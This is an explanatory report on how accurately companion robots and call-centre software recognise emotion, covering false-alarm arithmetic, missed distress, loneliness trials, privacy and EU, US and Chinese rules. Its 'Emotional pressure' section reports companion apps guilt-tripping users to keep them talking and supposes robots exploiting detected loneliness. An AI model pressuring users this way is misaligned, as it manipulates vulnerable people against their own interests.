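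People at home are also in an ordinary mood for most of the day, so most of a robot's distress alarms are false. Suppose an owner says 60 things a day to a robot, and one of them expresses distress. Suppose also that the robot detects 80% of distressed utterances and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average, it would raise about six false alarms a day and fewer than one correct alarm.

true alarms per day = 80% of 1 = 0.8

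false alarms per day = 10% of 59 = 5.9

share of alarms that are right = 0.8 / (0.8 + 5.9) = 12%

Over a year, that is about 290 true alarms, 2,150 false alarms and 73 missed cases, all for the same person. In a call centre, the errors are spread across thousands of callers, and an agent who hears the call can overrule the software. Someone who lives alone with a robot has nobody else there to do this. Users could correct the robot themselves, but a small child or a person with dementia may not be able to.

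Even a clear expression can be a misleading sign of mood. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), software detected a happy face at the start of the conversation in 21 cases with a robot partner and 22 with a human one. The paper notes that a smile signals friendly intent as well as mood. A robot that greets its owner each morning will therefore receive polite smiles, and software that counts them as happiness could record a good mood on a bad day.

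A companion robot meets the same few people every day, so it can learn how its owner sounds when calm and look for changes from that. This would help it avoid misreading a naturally flat voice. It would help less with slow changes, such as the loss of facial movement in early Parkinson's disease, which software could mistake for a mood that worsens over months.

### Missed distress

A three-year-old in the Cambridge study told the toy Gabbo "I'm sad". Gabbo misheard, told the child not to worry, called itself "a happy little bot" and proposed to keep the fun going. The researchers note that this may have signalled to the child that the sadness was unimportant. The error was in speech recognition rather than in reading tone, since the child had stated the emotion in plain words.

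Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries that young children may tell the toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult, and get no comfort from either if the toy misreads them. Similarly, a father could go without comfort if a robot misreads him and his daughter calls less often because the robot is supposed to tell her when something is wrong.

Large models may also describe people too cheerfully. Hong and colleagues compared Gemini's descriptions of 36 videos with those of human observers. In the videos, a robot handed things to someone making a bird feeder. In one clip, an observer saw concentration along with concern and slight anxiety, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reported concentration and no strong emotion. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, its descriptions averaged 0.58 higher than the observers'. The team treats this as good agreement because both were positive, but a robot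 that erred in this direction would tend to overlook mild distress.

Words can make up for some of this when people say what is wrong. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* includes an account from Intuition Robotics of a user who repeatedly told its robot, ElliQ, that she felt unwell. ElliQ asked for permission to tell her contact person, and she went to hospital, where doctors treated her for a urinary tract infection that had become sepsis. This is a single case described by the robot's maker, and it depended on understanding words and on persistence, not on judging her tone or face. Someone who says "I'm fine" in a weak voice would be a better test of emotion recognition.

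### Distress where there is none

Hong and colleagues named their paper after the opposite error, in which software reads a frown of concentration as anger. They compared Gemini with an older system that combines DeepFace, which assigns one of seven emotions to a face, with a program that lists the objects in view. The older system's output averaged 0.43 lower in sentiment than the observers' descriptions, and the team concludes that it often misread neutral or positive people as negative.

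That conclusion may go too far. The sentiment measure scores the emotional charge of the words, so a bare list such as "neutral person, scissors, chair" scores about zero even when the face reading is correct. Long descriptions with words like "pleasant" and "engaged" score high, so the length of the descriptions may explain part of both gaps. When the team made Gemini choose from the same seven emotions, its labels were not significantly closer to the observers' descriptions than DeepFace's were. Gemini's clearest advantage was in describing the scene, including what the person was doing. Wang's test is stronger evidence of false distress, because two face models labelled most of older people's neutral faces sad or angry.

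Six unnecessary questions a day could annoy an owner enough to unplug the robot, or make a healthy person wonder whether something is wrong. Mistaken alerts to relatives do more harm. A son who gets several mistaken messages a week about his mother's mood will probably stop reading them, and may then miss one about a real problem.

### A confident reply to the wrong emotion

A mistake about the owner's mood is obvious when the robot's reply names an emotion, but it can go unnoticed when the robot asks "How are you feeling?" One adapted apology in the sweets experiment thanked the person for their "thoughtful concentration and engagement", which would sound odd to somebody who was bored. Praise for a "wonderful laugh" would be worse if the person had laughed from embarrassment.

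The descriptions in that experiment matched what observers saw better than what users reported feeling. Hong and colleagues converted each text into a vector and measured how similar the vectors were, with a maximum score of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.860 against outside observers in the first study and 0.693 against users' own reports in the second. Some of the drop may have other causes, because the two studies used different tasks and users wrote their reports after the delivery. Still, the drop is consistent with the evidence from acted dialogues and customer chats, where outsiders and speakers also chose different labels.

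*Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots* (2010) reports a survey in which 133 people watched videos of a robot whose empathy was accurate, neutral or inaccurate, in a good or a bad situation. They trusted the robot less when its response did not fit the user's emotion. But when the situation was bad, they rated the robot as more empathic if it responded as though the situation were good, perhaps because they took the response as an attempt to cheer the user up.

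The experiment therefore suggests that the right response doesn't always mirror the detected emotion. It also shows that ratings can mislead a designer, because a robot can be rated more empathetic for a reply that doesn't fit. Gabbo's reply to the sad child was cheerful too, and the Cambridge researchers thought it inappropriate. The people in the 2010 experiment were watching somebody else's conversation, which is different from being sad and hearing a cheerful reply.

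### Whether people forgive, correct or withdraw

In interviews, 31 of the 40 participants in the sweets experiment preferred the adapted apologies to the fixed one, and several called the robot sincere. Hong and colleagues report that people without experience of service robots tended to find the apology sincere even when the robot had misread their emotion. A smaller group, mainly people familiar with robots, found the same behaviour patronising, and one called the repeated apology "very disrespectful".

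The preference for the adapted apology may have little to do with accurate recognition. Gemini's descriptions matched participants' own reports about as closely among those who preferred the adapted apology (0.697) as among those who preferred the fixed one (0.678), and the difference was not significant. The adapted apologies were also longer and warmer than the fixed one. The experiment had no condition in which the robot adapted its apology to a randomly chosen emotion, so participants may simply have preferred a longer, warmer apology.

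Participants trusted the robot less after it failed to deliver properly, whichever apology they heard, even one they liked. They said this was because the robot was unreliable. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found a similar pattern with other kinds of error. Expressive apologies made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's abilities, and people became less willing to hand it tasks after as few as two errors. The study recommends that robots start checking with the user after repeated mistakes. For a companion robot, this could mean asking about the owner's mood for a while instead of guessing.

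Older people may be more tolerant of robots' mistakes. In an experiment on robots that help with bathing and feeding, younger adults' trust fell significantly after the robot made mistakes, while older adults' trust did not change significantly after mistakes in the feeding task. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports that older participants, and people new to robots, often judged the robot on things unrelated to its performance. These were physical errors, but the finding suggests that an older owner may keep trusting a robot that reads emotion badly.

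*A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* covers five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. The robot gave slow, off-topic and repetitive replies, yet the women kept up short daily exchanges, such as greetings and talk about the weather, and four of them wanted to continue. They seem to have withdrawn from deeper conversation while keeping the robot. A maker would be wrong to take this daily use as proof that the robot understood emotions well.

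Children in the Cambridge study reacted more openly, and several became visibly frustrated when the toy didn't seem to be listening. Studies of how often users of any age correct a robot's reading of their mood are hard to find. Without corrections, a robot that adapts to its owner may learn from its misreadings as if they were correct.

### Does recognition cause the benefit?

The main argument for companion robots is that they may reduce loneliness, and the evidence is encouraging. Three recent reviews pooled earlier studies and reported the change in loneliness in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. Negative numbers mean less loneliness.

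| Review | Studies pooled | Change in loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Mehrabi and Ghezelbash | 19, on robots and voice assistants for older people | −0.59 |
| Satake and colleagues | 4, on talking robots for older people | −0.48 |
| Satake and colleagues | 6, on talking software without a robot body, for older people | −0.27 |
| *Digital bridges to social connection* | 2, on robotic pets in long-term care | −1.17 |
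| *Digital bridges to social connection* | 2, on conversational robots | −0.08 |

Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), in *Wired for companionship*, found signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, which would inflate the average benefit. The benefit was smaller for people living at home than for those in institutions. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, could only compare people before and after they used a device, because too few studies had suitable control groups. People who volunteer when they feel especially lonely may improve even without a device.

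Robotic pets are the strongest reason to doubt that emotion recognition produces the benefit. A robotic seal or cat responds to touch and sound but doesn't try to identify its owner's mood, and these pets had the largest effect in the table. The conversational robots in the same review had almost no effect, although one of the two studies involved younger people with mental health problems. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no significant difference between pets, humanoid robots and voice assistants, but their confidence intervals are too wide to rule out substantial differences. They also found no improvement in later studies, which might have been expected if better technology helped. Only one of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed used a large language model, so there is little evidence about the newest robots.

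*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025), the best-controlled recent home trial, recruited 73 lonely people over 65 who lived alone in or near Tokyo. About half, chosen at random, received the small robot BOCCO emo for four weeks, and the others received nothing. On a scale from 20 to 80, loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it, a difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). That is less than half of the seven points the researchers had treated as meaningful when they planned the trial. Well-being also improved.

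BOCCO emo sent its owner's voice messages to trained operators, who worked in shifts around the clock, and spoke their written replies aloud. Any recognition of emotion was therefore human. The robot also carried messages from relatives and delivered quizzes and reminders. Murayama and Takase expect the result to apply to automated robots, because people in studies of those robots described similar experiences. But they also report that participants found the conversations authentic because humans had written them. Although the trial is good evidence for a robot that connects lonely people with other people, it is weak evidence for one that detects emotion by itself.

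Companion robots have had some success without human operators. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, in which the 30 with an AI care robot improved more than the others in loneliness, isolation and depression. Interviewees credited the robot's presence and companionship, a restored routine and greater confidence. Another robot in the review, the doll-like Hyodol, produced reductions that were not statistically significant.

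ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, reports much larger effects. New York State's Office for the Aging, which gave the robot to more than 800 people, announced a 95% reduction in loneliness, according to The Robot Report. That is far outside the range of the pooled studies, and the state ran the pilot with the company. The figure may be the share of users who said they felt less lonely, like the 93% in a later company survey. An independent trial would be expensive. Elizabeth Broadbent, who studies robots for older people, told The Robot Report that even the relatively cheap robotic seal Paro costs $3,000 to $5,000, so few academics can give one to 200 people.

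In a survey by Intuition Robotics (2022), ElliQ's users ranked what made the robot feel like a companion. Questions about their well-being came first, greetings and goodbyes second, and empathetic responses third. A robot can do the first two on a timer. The third may need some emotion recognition, though the user's words alone may often be enough.

The obvious experiment is to give people the same robot with and without emotion recognition. *Closing the Affective Loop* (2026) did a version of this with the small robot Misty II. One system replied using only what the person had said, and the other also took account of changes in the speaker's and the robot's emotions. Five people used each system for five minutes and rated it for naturalness, empathy and satisfaction. A test like this can find faults in a prototype, but it is far too small and short to show an effect on loneliness.

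### Attachment

Better recognition could strengthen an owner's attachment, whether or not that is good for the owner. In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025), people who talked with a NAO robot that adapted to their emotions rated its ability to think and know higher than people who talked with a static version did (25.5 against 21.5 points). With 34 participants, that difference is only just significant, and the 0.7-point difference for emotional capacities is too small to mean anything. The adaptive robot also talked about its own feelings, such as having felt frustrated, so the script may have caused the difference in ratings.

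Recognition errors don't necessarily prevent attachment. Children in the Cambridge study hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it they loved it, despite its poor replies. When one five-year-old expressed love for the toy, it answered with a reminder to follow "the guidelines provided". Goodacre cautions that the affection may simply reflect a vivid imagination. An early-years practitioner feared that children would bond with something they "think loves them back, but doesn't". The researchers recommend limiting how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them. According to UNB, Curio responded that its products are built around parental control and transparency.

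The Tokyo trial found no sign that the robot replaced human company, which is the usual fear for adults. Participants had about 37 contacts a month with friends and relatives before and after, with or without the robot. But the trial lasted only four weeks, and the confidence interval allows for a change of nearly eight contacts in either direction. Some users do become deeply attached. The Robot Report says ElliQ's users see it as something between a therapist and a spouse. Berlinger et al. (2026) analysed the ElliQ team's internal and public documents and found that the team had made it a principle to prevent overdependence and to be honest about what the robot is.

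UBTECH plans to donate 100 customised U1 robots in 2026. Each will reproduce a particular person's face and voice and keep a long-term memory of the user. The donations are meant for older adults living alone, families in difficulty, and children growing up apart from one or both parents, although UBTECH sells the U1 only for use by adults. A child may find it hard to let go of a robot with an absent mother's face and voice, and the robot would be more convincing if it responded accurately to the child's feelings.

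### Emotional pressure

The clearest evidence of emotional pressure comes from chatbots without bodies. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,200 real goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the app tried to keep the user talking, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

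These apps needed only to detect that somebody was saying goodbye. A robot that also recognised loneliness could make its appeal when the owner was least able to refuse, and it could learn which appeals worked on that person. A robot can also start the conversation. UBTECH advertises that the U1 can respond without a wake word, the phrase that activates most voice assistants, and describes a "proactive care engine". But accurate recognition could also let a robot detect that its owner is irritated and wants quiet. Which use prevails depends on whether the maker earns more from long conversations or from satisfied owners.

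### Intimate data

Emotion recognition also requires the robot to observe its owner closely. The U1 has microphones, cameras in its eyes and sensors in its chest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026). UBTECH says that owners control their data, the robot processes most of it locally, and hardware controls let users protect their privacy. These measures would reduce the privacy risk if they work as described, but a robot that responds without a wake word has to keep listening.

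Recordings can leak even from simple toys. In 2017 the security researcher Troy Hunt reported that the makers of CloudPets, stuffed animals that exchanged voice messages between children and parents, had exposed the details of more than 800,000 accounts online, along with access to about two million recordings. Current toys collect full conversations, and the Cambridge team found that many of their makers' privacy practices were unclear or lacked important details. The women who lived with a robot for 18 months also raised concerns about its camera and voice recognition.

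Stored emotion labels add a further risk, because they turn hours of ordinary talk into a short record that is easy to search and share. A year of daily mood estimates could interest an insurer, or relatives who dispute a will. The owner may have to argue against a false record of depression, and even an accurate record reveals more than many people tell their families. According to Intuition Robotics, ElliQ asks for permission before it contacts anyone, which gives the owner some control over who learns of a bad day. That safeguard is weaker for an owner with dementia, who may agree without understanding the request.

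## Which uses do laws and company policies restrict?

The European Union bans employers and schools from using software that infers people's emotions from their voices or faces. It allows companies to use the same software on customers, subject to conditions. China, California and New York have rules for AI companions, some of which require a product to respond when a user is in danger. Most of the strictest rules apply regardless of how accurate the system is, and neither the European nor the American rules set a minimum accuracy.

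### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI by level of risk, defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, gait or typing. Under the GDPR, data count as biometric only if they can identify the person, but the AI Act has no such condition. A call centre therefore can't avoid the Act by keeping its callers anonymous.

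The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain what the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition covers. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The definition covers software that infers emotion from typing rhythm, but not from written text. Counting how often a newsreader smiles isn't emotion recognition, but concluding that the newsreader is happy is. Pain and fatigue count as physical states, not emotions, so a car may check whether its driver is drowsy. Calling anger an "angry attitude" doesn't take a system outside the definition, and the Act lists satisfaction as an emotion.

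This boundary depends on the kind of data, not on how well the software works. Transcripts worked about as well as sound on the clinical calls described earlier, so a company that switched from analysing voices to analysing transcripts might lose little accuracy and perhaps fall outside the definition. It is unclear whether transcripts fall outside it, because the Commission's example is the tone of a written article, not a software transcript of speech.

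### Reading staff and reading customers

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits inferring emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission, a call centre breaks Article 5 if it tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition, but not if it tracks customers' anger by voice, for example to help employees cope with angry callers. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), also lists tracking call-centre employees' emotions as forbidden.

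A telephone call contains both voices, however. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* interprets the Commission as allowing the analysis of customers only if the centre doesn't track employees' emotions at the same time. The software would then have to separate the two speakers reliably, and mistakes would have legal as well as practical consequences. Software that looks for aggression in a stadium will also inevitably capture some security staff, but the Commission considers it outside the ban if staff aren't its main target. The operator must still try to avoid screening them and make sure that it doesn't harm them.

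As worded, the ban may not cover software that infers only the customer's emotion, like Budapest Bank's, even when the employer uses the results to rate agents. But the Act separately lists software that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so stricter requirements will apply to it later.

An employer may use emotion recognition to train an agent if the results never reach the people responsible for personnel decisions and can't affect the agent's assessment or promotion. The medical and safety exceptions are narrower than they sound:

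- Therapeutic use means certified medical devices. Software that looks for burnout or depression among staff remains illegal, as does general monitoring of stress.
- Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't qualify.
- An employer may measure the stress of someone who handles dangerous machines or chemicals, but may not use the data to judge that person's work.
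- Software that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions is lawful.

An employer who wants to relieve tired agents can still use records such as the length of calls, which aren't biometric data.

In education, the ban depends on who requires the software. A person may use an app that infers emotion to learn a language at home, but a school may not require its pupils to use it. A talking toy that infers a child's mood from their voice would probably be lawful at home but not in a nursery that counts as an education institution.

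The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban: emotion recognition has limited reliability, specificity and generalisability, and employers and schools have power over the people they would be monitoring. Barrett and colleagues set similar conditions of reliability, specificity and generalisability for reading emotion from faces. Better software would weaken the first reason but not the second, because a customer service agent who can't safely refuse monitoring loses more privacy to an accurate system than to an inaccurate one. The ban therefore has no exception for accurate systems.

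### Conditions for reading customers and robot owners

Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition from biometric data as high-risk. It permits these systems but imposes requirements on the companies that make and use them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list as high-risk call-centre software that analyses callers' voices to compile satisfaction statistics or to decide when an angry caller should reach a human agent. They also list a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood, even if nobody else sees the result.

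The draft says that an AI companion that works through language can be high-risk if it is intended to infer emotion from voice or video, though such companions are not high-risk as a group. A robot that judges its owner's mood by face and tone would therefore be high-risk if its maker sold it in the EU, while one that responded only to the owner's words would not be, at least under this heading.

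In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the high-risk requirements for emotion recognition until 2 December 2027. The ban and the duty to inform people kept their original dates, as the law firm Steptoe confirms.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from | Does accuracy matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | No |
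| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people | 2 February 2025 | No |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Requirements for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Yes, but with no fixed threshold |

The delay may permanently exempt some products. A system on the market by December 2027 has to comply only if its maker later changes its design significantly, so a call centre that buys software now might never receive a compliant version. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

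Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose, and the maker must state in the instructions how accurate it is and which measure was used. This would give buyers figures that vendors seldom publish today. But a maker could still choose a flattering measure, like the one behind the 92.5% score in the Mandarin clinic study. Technical standards could prevent this by specifying how to test, but they are late, which the EU gives as one reason for the postponement.

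The same regulation also allows companies that use high-risk systems, as well as those that make them, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A call centre could use such data to check whether its software flags calm callers from one group more often than those from another.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, an organisation that uses emotion recognition must tell people when the system is analysing them. Under this rule, Budapest Bank would have had to tell its callers. The notice doesn't have to include the error rate. The duty also doesn't cover somebody who uses a robot privately, because that person isn't a "deployer" in the Act's sense. A grandchild who visits may therefore never learn that the robot is analysing faces, unless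 the company that runs the service counts as the deployer.

The bans on manipulation and exploitation matter most for companion robots. They prohibit AI that distorts people's behaviour through manipulative techniques, or by exploiting their age, disability or social situation, in ways likely to cause significant harm. A robot that detected loneliness and used it to talk an isolated owner into a ruinous purchase could violate these bans. Appeals that only prolong a conversation would be harder to prosecute, because somebody would have to show significant harm.

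### Companions that have to notice distress

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure that makes reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer that user to crisis services. Operators must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and every three hours during a long conversation. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. Unlike the EU, New York includes text analysis in its definition of emotion recognition.

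California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure, and a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, using evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. Users who suffer harm can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Both states exclude chatbots that only serve customers, so these rules don't affect call centres. They probably do cover a robot that maintains a relationship with its owner.

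These duties are easier to meet than a duty to recognise emotion because they depend on what the user expresses. An operator can search the user's words for signs of suicidal intent without interpreting a flat voice. A robot still has to recognise the words correctly, which the toy Gabbo failed to do.

Suicidal thoughts, like angry callers, are rare enough that most of a detector's flags can be false. If 100 of 100,000 conversations contain suicidal thoughts, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 90 correct flags and 999 false ones.

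true alarms = 90% of 100 = 90

false alarms = 1% of 99,900 = 999

share of alarms that are right = 90 / (90 + 999) = 8%

An alarm that is right 8% of the time is accurate enough to justify showing a helpline number, because a mistaken message wastes a few seconds of the user's time, while failing to show one when it is needed could lead to a death. It would not justify calling the user's family each time. The American laws require only the helpline message, so they can work with imperfect detection.

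The Cyberspace Administration of China proposed a more demanding duty in December 2025. Its draft required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the product, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly proposed suicide, a person had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Dependence is easier to measure than emotion, since a provider can count hours of use. Assessing emotion requires an ability that recognisers lack with ordinary speakers, and false alarms do more harm when they are sent to relatives.

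Five government bodies issued China's final measures on AI companion and emotional interaction services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The law firm lists emotional dependency and psychological harm among the risks that led to the measures. The final wording of the duties may differ from the draft. The measures also ban content for minors that could trigger extreme emotional responses or encourage unsafe behaviour, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).

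The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the definition in China's draft rules might include only AI companions or nearly every chatbot. Xinhua describes the final rules as covering systems that simulate human personality in "continuous emotional interactions" with users, which suggests the narrower meaning. On that reading, the rules would probably cover a home robot that talks to its owner every day but not a customer-service bot that apologises once.

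### Withdrawals, warnings and false claims

Microsoft restricted emotion recognition before any of these laws applied. In June 2022 it announced that its Azure Face service would stop inferring emotional states, along with gender, age and several other attributes. Azure Face was one of the two services in which Rhue had found racial disparities. Microsoft cited privacy, the lack of consensus on what "emotions" are, and the difficulty of generalising the link between face and feeling across uses, regions and groups of people. A more accurate model could generalise better but wouldn't remove the privacy concern.

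The withdrawal was narrower than many headlines implied. Microsoft kept the technology in Seeing AI, an app that describes surroundings to people with visual impairments (Fortune, 2022). The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that the withdrawal applied only to Azure Face, and that Microsoft promised only careful analysis of other systems that claim to infer emotion. Developers can also now use general-purpose models instead, which will describe the emotion in a video when asked, as Gemini did for the robot that delivered sweets.

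Providers of general-purpose models can restrict emotion recognition through their terms of use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The rule copies the EU's ban but applies in every country. It also isn't limited to biometric data, so it would cover a manager who pastes a customer service agent's chat messages into the model and asks how the agent was feeling. The rule is hard to enforce because such a request looks much like an ordinary question about a text.

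Britain has no equivalent ban, but its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations against "emotion AI" in October 2022. Stephen Bonner, then a deputy commissioner, said such technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever." His office had not seen any that met data protection requirements, and it warned of discrimination. The warning was based largely on doubts about accuracy, which better evidence could in principle resolve, but Bonner also questioned whether the technology was proportionate and fair.

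Consumer law deals with accuracy most directly, because companies must be able to support any figure they advertise. The closest precedent is the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 2025 action against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text, because its model had been built for academic writing. The FTC's order forbids such claims without reliable evidence. Emotion recognisers trained on actors and sold for ordinary conversation have the same weakness. If UBTECH advertised its accuracy figure for the U1 robot to American buyers, it would have to support that figure.

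### What industry objects to

Objections about cost led the European Union to give makers of emotion recognition systems 16 more months to comply with the law, which delayed protection for customers by the same period. In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, the EU acknowledges that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

Another objection is that the high-risk category is too broad. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* predicts that the smartwatch example will cause debate among makers of wearable devices. The makers have a reasonable case about errors, because a wearer can ignore a wrong reading and no employer or company acts on it. Their case is weaker on privacy, because the European Commission calls the inference itself intrusive, whoever sees the result, and a stored record of moods can reach other people later.

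Companies could also object that the law regulates the data a system analyses rather than the decisions based on it. A company that wrongly marks a customer as hostile after analysing their voice has to meet the high-risk requirements, while a rival that makes the same mistake from typed messages does not. Rules based on consequences would distinguish between asking a customer an extra question and putting a note on their file, which is the difference that matters most to the customer. But these rules would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can find out whether a product analyses voices much more easily than how its mistakes harm people.
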